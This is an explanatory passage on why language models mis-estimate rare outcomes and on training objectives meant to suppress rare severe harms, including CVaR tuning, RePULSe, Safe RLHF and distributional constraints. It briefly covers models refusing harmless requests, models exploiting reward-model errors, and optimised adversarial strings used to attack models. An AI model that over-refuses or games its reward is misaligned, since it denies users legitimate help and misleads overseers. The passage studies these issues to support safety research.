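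Little evidence supports relying on data or prompts for rare outcomes. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to state the probabilities that a traveller would choose each of 300 US airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a low temperature. For travellers from Indianapolis, the main model gave a probability above zero to 19 airports in one response and to 32 across all 20 responses. For a smaller model, the count rose from 29 to 100. Any one response therefore gave most airports a probability of zero, and the airports given zero varied between responses.

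The models' most likely airports stabilised after a few responses, but the others varied more. Once the most likely airports were stable, responses differed 2.1 to 2.3 times as much outside the top five as within it. Huang and colleagues say this gap is expected, because small changes in small probabilities look large when they are compared only with each other. They conclude that a few responses are enough to find the most likely outcomes but not to describe the tail.

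Averaging many responses would reduce this noise but would not remove a consistent error. If a rare outcome appears in one response out of 20 with a stated probability of 2%, its average probability is 0.1%, and that figure depends entirely on one response. Two versions of Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, also gave the same favourite airport for only about 30% of the traveller profiles, so at least one must have been wrong about many travellers.

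The study did not compare the stated probabilities with real choices, and choosing an unusual airport isn't a severe event. A direct test would be to ask a model for the probabilities of outcomes with known rates, such as complications that affect one patient in 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and report the ratio of each stated rate to the real one. Rounding alone could spoil the results, because a model that gives whole percentages has to put a one-in-1,000 outcome at either zero or ten times its true rate.

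Where developers know the real rate of an outcome, they don't need the model to estimate it. For the psychiatric patients in Keough's audit, software could randomly assign a severe score to 0.6% of simulated adults and prompt the model to write a patient with that score. This would set the share of requests for severe patients, but researchers would still have to check that the model doesn't refuse those requests or make the patients milder than requested.

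### Choosing the content before the wording

A related method builds this separation into training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), the researchers put short tags before each passage of the pretraining text, giving details such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to write the tags first and then a passage that fits them. If z stands for the tags, x for the prompt and y for the response, the probability of a response is

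P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

where R is the probability of choosing those tags and Q is the probability of the response given the tags. Supervised fine-tuning normally changes both. Springer and colleagues left the tags out of the loss at that stage, so training improved the wording of responses without directly teaching the model to prefer the narrower subjects of the fine-tuning data.

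In one study, researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and asked each for stories. They measured the diversity of the stories by the entropy of features such as characters and places.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

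The largest model lost about a sixth as much diversity as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, and its average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same. The benefit was smaller for the 1-billion-parameter model, which still lost nearly half as much diversity as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model wrote without the tags. The method also worked much less well without tags in pretraining, so developers can't easily add it to an existing model.

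The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. If raters mark down grim stories, preference tuning could still teach the model to avoid the tags that lead to them. Training can also still change the tags' probabilities when the tags are left out of the loss, because the same parameters produce the tags and the text.

None of the tests used tags for severity, but developers might be able to control it with the same method. They could tag each passage with its outcome, such as recovery or death, and then choose tags at their real frequencies when generating. Preserving the frequencies from pretraining would not be enough, because text doesn't report events in proportion to how often they happen; newspapers, for example, cover nearly every plane crash but very few safe landings.

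## Can the training objective be made to weigh severity?

The standard objective, average reward, already weighs severity in principle, because it multiplies each output's score by its probability. An output that appears once in 10 million responses and does 10 million units of harm lowers the average by 1, as much as one unit of harm in every response would. But this works only if the reward reflects the true size of the harm, which preference comparisons measure poorly, and if training samples the output often enough to learn from it, which is unlikely when sampling is random.

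Researchers have proposed objectives that give bad outputs more weight, search for them during training or limit the harm they do. These objectives can make bad outputs rarer, but most tests involve faults far more common than one in a million. The objectives could also make a model less helpful or suppress accurate descriptions of grim events.

### When training never draws the bad output

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the software moves the model's weights in the direction

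average of (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y).

Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more probable. Training directly lowers the probability of a response that scores below the baseline only if the model happened to write it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the probability of any other bad response can fall only indirectly, when other responses become more probable or when the network generalises from similar responses.

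An output with a probability of 10⁻⁷ appears 0.1 times on average in a million training responses. About 90% of training runs of that size would never sample it, so they couldn't correct it directly. Most of the others would sample it once and overestimate its effect tenfold.

A larger penalty for a severe output doesn't help if the model never samples that output during training. Zhao and colleagues add that changing the reward to punish low scores more heavily usually lowers average performance. DPO trains on stored comparisons, which may likewise contain few or no examples of the severe output.

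Direct corrections also become rarer as training succeeds. Suppose that a model has one acceptable answer and one bad answer, which scores s points lower. Under the idealised gradient ascent that Sinha and colleagues analysed, the log odds of the bad answer fall at a rate of about 2sp when its probability p is small. After an amount of training t, this leaves

p ≈ 1/(2st).

Each tenfold reduction therefore takes ten times as much training as the one before. A larger s speeds up every stage in proportion, so a reward of the right size would help a lot if training could calculate exact averages. But training uses real samples, and the bad answer eventually stops appearing in them. Much of the reduction may still come from generalisation, because a model that learns to withhold instructions for one weapon may also withhold them for others.

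### Training on the worst responses

Developers can replace average reward with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of this kind, from 2024. In each round the model writes a batch of responses, and the method eventually updates the model using only the lowest-scoring ones. Using only these from the start would leave the model few good responses to learn from, so the method begins with the whole batch and gradually narrows it to the worst fraction α. With a batch of 100 and α = 0.2, it would end up using the 20 worst responses.

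In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained to finish film reviews in a positive tone, however negative the opening. The table shows the average sentiment of the model's continuations for the most negative openings and its perplexity on positive reviews. Higher sentiment and lower perplexity are better.

| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 39.6 |
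| Ordinary preference tuning | −1.16 | 44.3 |
| Risk-averse tuning | −0.44 | 47.4 |

Risk-averse tuning did better than ordinary tuning on the hardest openings but was slightly worse at predicting normal text. The evidence for the gain is moderate, because the researchers ran each method only three times and the difference in sentiment is about twice its standard error. They found similar gains on two toxicity tasks and in a single run with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 improved the average reward further but raised perplexity.

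This method fixes α before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes α as an input, so developers can change it later without retraining. For each prompt and each value of α, training maximises

average of [η − (1/α) · max(η − G, 0)],

where G is the response's reward minus its share of the KL penalty, and η is a threshold that a separate network learns to predict. A response that scores above the threshold contributes η, while one below it loses 1/α times the shortfall. Suppose that nine of ten responses score 5 and one scores −5. At α = 0.2, the best threshold is 5 and the average shortfall is 1, so the formula gives 5 − 5 × 1 = 0. This is the average of the two worst scores, 5 and −5.

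Liu and colleagues trained on α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested the model at values in between. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model on two tasks, avoiding harmful replies and writing positive reviews. Each figure is the average score over the worst 20% or 80% of responses, and higher scores are better.

| Training method | Harm task, worst 20% | Harm task, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
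|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Older method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Older method, separate model for each test | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each test, and it needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than one of them. On the harm task, another language model, used as a judge, chose the separately trained models in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Training on the worst 10% on that task also gave better results over the worst 80% than training on the worst 90% did. On reviews, training on the worst 10% seemed to lower the broader average, but scores varied so much between the five runs that this difference may be noise.

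These experiments do not test rare catastrophes, since even the smallest α covers a tenth of all responses. Averaging over the worst fraction α multiplies an outcome's weight by at most 1/α, which is 10 at α = 0.1. Suppose a catastrophic output has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the reward model scores it 10 points below everything else. That output would lower the ordinary average by 0.000001 and the average of the worst 10% by 0.00001. Mild faults that occur in 5% of responses and score one point low would lower the average of the worst 10% by 0.5.

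Setting α to 10⁻⁷ would give the catastrophe enough weight, but then only one response in 10 million would fall in the tail. Zhao and colleagues describe this waste of samples as a central difficulty of CVaR training. An output that is never sampled during training has no effect on the update, however small α is.

The weight given to a rare catastrophe also depends on whether the objective selects the worst responses to each prompt separately or to all prompts together. Liu and colleagues' objective takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in a million always produces a catastrophe, all responses to that prompt are equally bad, so the objective gives the catastrophe no extra weight. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst responses from the whole batch, which would give the dangerous prompt more weight if that prompt appears in the batch.

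### Searching for bad outputs during training

Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem directly with a method called RePULSe. A second language model learns to write responses that the first would score badly on, and training then lowers the first model's probability of writing them. The loss is

−(average of r(y) under π) + c · (average of log π(y) under σ),

where π is the model that developers want to improve, σ is a distribution that favours bad outputs, and c sets the weight of the extra term. Minimising the first part raises average reward, and minimising the second makes the outputs favoured by σ less probable. The main experiments use

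σ(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(−k·r(y)),

with k controlling how strongly σ favours low scores. Including π(y) keeps the search focused on outputs that the model might actually produce.

Suppose a bad output has probability 10⁻⁷ under π and scores 10 points below everything else. That output makes up about 0.2% of σ at k = 1 and 98% at k = 2. The exponential factor at k = 2 is about 490 million, compared with a maximum factor of 10 for CVaR at α = 0.1. The bad output would remain a large part of σ until its probability under π fell to a few in a billion. Below that, the extra correction would start to fade.

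The software can't sample from σ exactly, so the second model, called the proposal, learns to approximate it. Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with the forward KL divergence so that it will cover many kinds of bad output instead of repeating one. The software draws several responses from the proposal, reweights them by importance sampling and uses them in the extra term. The proposal keeps learning because σ changes whenever the main model does.

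They first tested this by having a small version of GPT-2 complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. With outputs this short, the researchers could add up the probability of every bad output instead of estimating the total from samples.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then made little progress, much as the formula for p predicts. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. This is clear evidence for the mechanism, but the experiment used two-token outputs and a short list of bad words, which are much easier to search than full answers.

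The larger experiments used a 135-million-parameter model that generated up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model that generated up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some meant to provoke bad answers. RePULSe samples responses from both the main model and the proposal, which roughly doubles the computation for each update, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of responses. RePULSe therefore made half as many updates to the main model, but still achieved a better balance between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the rate of bad outputs than the other methods. For the smaller model, the improvement appeared only where bad outputs were already relatively infrequent.

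Models trained with RePULSe also seemed to resist attacks better. The researchers added an optimised string of tokens to each of ten prompts and sampled 1,000 responses to each modified prompt. An attack succeeded if any response scored below a set threshold. RePULSe reduced the success rate, but ten prompts are too few for a precise comparison.

None of this shows that RePULSe can remove a one-in-a-million fault from a realistic model. The tests used 50,000 responses per training run for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger one, too few to measure such a rate directly. The proposal may also need some bad outputs to learn from before it can produce more. It can probably improve gradually if slightly bad responses lead towards worse ones, but it may never find a dangerous response that is unlike anything else the model writes. Zhao and colleagues expect learning to be harder when the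 original model already behaves well.

The RePULSe experiments also used fairly strong KL penalties, which let training come close to convergence on limited computing power. With weaker penalties, methods that made twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if somebody stole or released it, since its purpose is to generate the worst responses it can.

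### Separate limits on harm

Developers can also limit harm separately instead of combining it with helpfulness in one score. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Developers then train a reward model r on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the harm labels, and solve

maximise average r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average C ≤ τ.

Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (on 69.0% and 66.5% of comparisons, respectively) than when they made a single overall judgement (61.7%). *BeaverTails* (2023) describes enforcing the limit on average cost by subtracting λ · C from the reward and adjusting λ during training. When average cost is too high, λ rises and harm counts for more. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the method requires a lot of memory and computation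 because it needs three trained models (the reward model, the cost model and the language model).

A limit on average cost can allow a catastrophe if enough other responses are very safe. If 999 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 999, the average is 0, which satisfies a limit of 0. Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. both make this criticism. Setting a minimum cost for safe responses would prevent them from cancelling out harm, but the result would still depend on how much higher a cost the cost model assigns to a catastrophe than to a minor fault.

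Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, account for uncertainty about the average. During training, their method limits the average cost plus a margin that grows with the variation in costs. It then tests the finished model on separate prompts and calculates

upper bound = average cost + t · σ/√m,

where m is the number of test responses, σ is their standard deviation, and t sets the confidence level. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

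In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model whose average cost was too high. This only just supports the guarantee, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. In single trials at five different limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest.

The guarantee concerns average cost, and its proof assumes that averages of test costs follow a normal distribution, which can fail when costs have a heavy tail. Suppose that ordinary responses have an average cost of −5, the limit is 0, and one response in 100,000 has a cost of 1 million. The true average is about 5, so the model is unsafe. A test of 4,000 responses has a 96% chance of including no such response, and the model would then probably pass. The paper gives an alternative bound for costs with a known maximum, without assuming normality. In this example,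 however, that bound would add about 17,000 to the measured average, so no useful model could pass. The guarantee also requires users' prompts to resemble the test prompts.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a comparison between whole distributions. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the tuned model and the starting model and compares them rank by rank. It requires

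Σ w(q) · max(Q_start(q) − Q_tuned(q), 0) ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at rank q, the weights w(q) add up to 1, and κ is the required improvement. (The paper uses an integral for continuous costs.) Equal weights make the comparison concern average cost, while putting all the weight on the highest-cost responses makes it concern CVaR.

This requirement counts improvements but does not subtract deterioration. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model could lower cost by 11 at 99% of ranks and raise it by 2,000 at the worst 1%. The weighted improvements would sum to 10.9, which meets the requirement, even though average cost would rise by about 9. Chittepu and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees the full improvement only if no part of the distribution gets worse. They say that such deterioration usually shrinks towards zero during training, but this is an observation rather than a guarantee,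 so developers would still have to check the tail.

They tested RAD on a model with 3 billion parameters, using the trained cost model to decide which responses were safe.

| Training method | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weight near one rank | 88% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% |
| RAD, four other sets of weights | 94–96% |

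The CVaR version had the highest share of safe responses and a better tail than Safe RLHF. It reduced average cost by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did, so choosing between the two methods seems to mean trading off ordinary harm against severe harm. Two of the seven RAD versions had a lower share of safe responses than Safe RLHF.

The advantage was much less certain on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training. An independent judge preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Those percentages varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs, so the difference could easily be noise. The results on the first test may be partly due to using the same cost model to train and grade the models.

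Developers can also trade helpfulness against harm after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model generates text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Lower quality and excessive refusal

If a model already has the highest possible average reward, adding a separate limit on harm can't increase that average and may reduce it. The reward model scored the CVaR version of RAD as less helpful than Safe RLHF, but it scored four of the other versions as about as helpful as Safe RLHF. In practice, training rarely finds the best possible model, so adding a limit on harm doesn't have to reduce the average reward. In 100 comparisons, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% and less helpful in 30%. It also preferred them for harmlessness, by 46% to 29%.

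A severity-aware objective may also encourage a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose that answers to a question about drug doses score 5 in 98% of cases and −30 in the 2% that give a wrong dose, while a refusal always scores 0. Answering scores 4.3 on average, so ordinary training favours it. The worst 10% of answers average −2, so CVaR training at α = 0.1 favours refusal. Whether refusal is the better choice depends on whether −30 is a realistic measure of the harm, which could range from a trivial error to a death.

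The main experiments on these methods measure reward, cost and judges' preferences, but not how often the models refuse harmless requests. A helpfulness score should fall when a model refuses too much, but the model could refuse a small group of legitimate requests without noticeably changing the average. To detect this, developers would need to test the model on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as nurses' questions about overdoses.

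Liu and colleagues argue that an adjustable α would let developers make a model more cautious for medical advice than for creative writing. But they offer no general rule for choosing α, and someone could raise it to make a model less cautious. They recommend restricting users to a tested range of values in high-stakes fields.

### Mistaken scores and grim descriptions

All these methods depend on a learned score to identify severe harm. If the reward model mistakenly gives a dangerous response a high score, CVaR training will leave it out of the tail, and a cost limit will not count it unless the separate cost model flags it. RePULSe would also tend to miss it, because at k = 2, scoring 5 points above the rest reduces a response's relative weight in σ by a factor of about 22,000.

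Errors in the other direction can lead training to suppress harmless text. Zhao and colleagues found that nonsense and irrelevant answers often scored badly too. They set the thresholds for counting bad outputs low enough to exclude most of these, but this also excluded some genuinely bad ones. The thresholds affected only the measurements, so the training objective still lowered the probability of whatever scored worst. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, and they recommend having human raters check the worst responses.

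A severity-aware objective can also suppress accurate descriptions of severe events. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, a review starts by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, and their risk-averse model continues it by calling the acting fantastic. This counts as success because the task was to make reviews positive, but a model trained in the same way on patient notes might write that a patient with a fatal illness recovered.

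CVaR training could remove such outcomes much faster than ordinary preference tuning. In the earlier example, 1% of simulated patients die and every death scores one point below a recovery. Ordinary tuning at β = 1 reduces deaths to 0.37%. Maximising the average score of the worst 10%, at the same β, increases the effective gap to ten points and reduces deaths to about 0.00005%. RePULSe could be even more damaging, because its second model would learn to write records of deaths so that training could make them less probable.

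Separate harm labels would help if raters judged what a response could do to people instead of how grim its subject was. An accurate record of a death would then get a much lower harm score than instructions for causing one. Even with perfect labels, these objectives would not make simulated deaths occur at the right rate. Developers would also have to add the real death rate as a target and penalise the model for producing too few or too many deaths.
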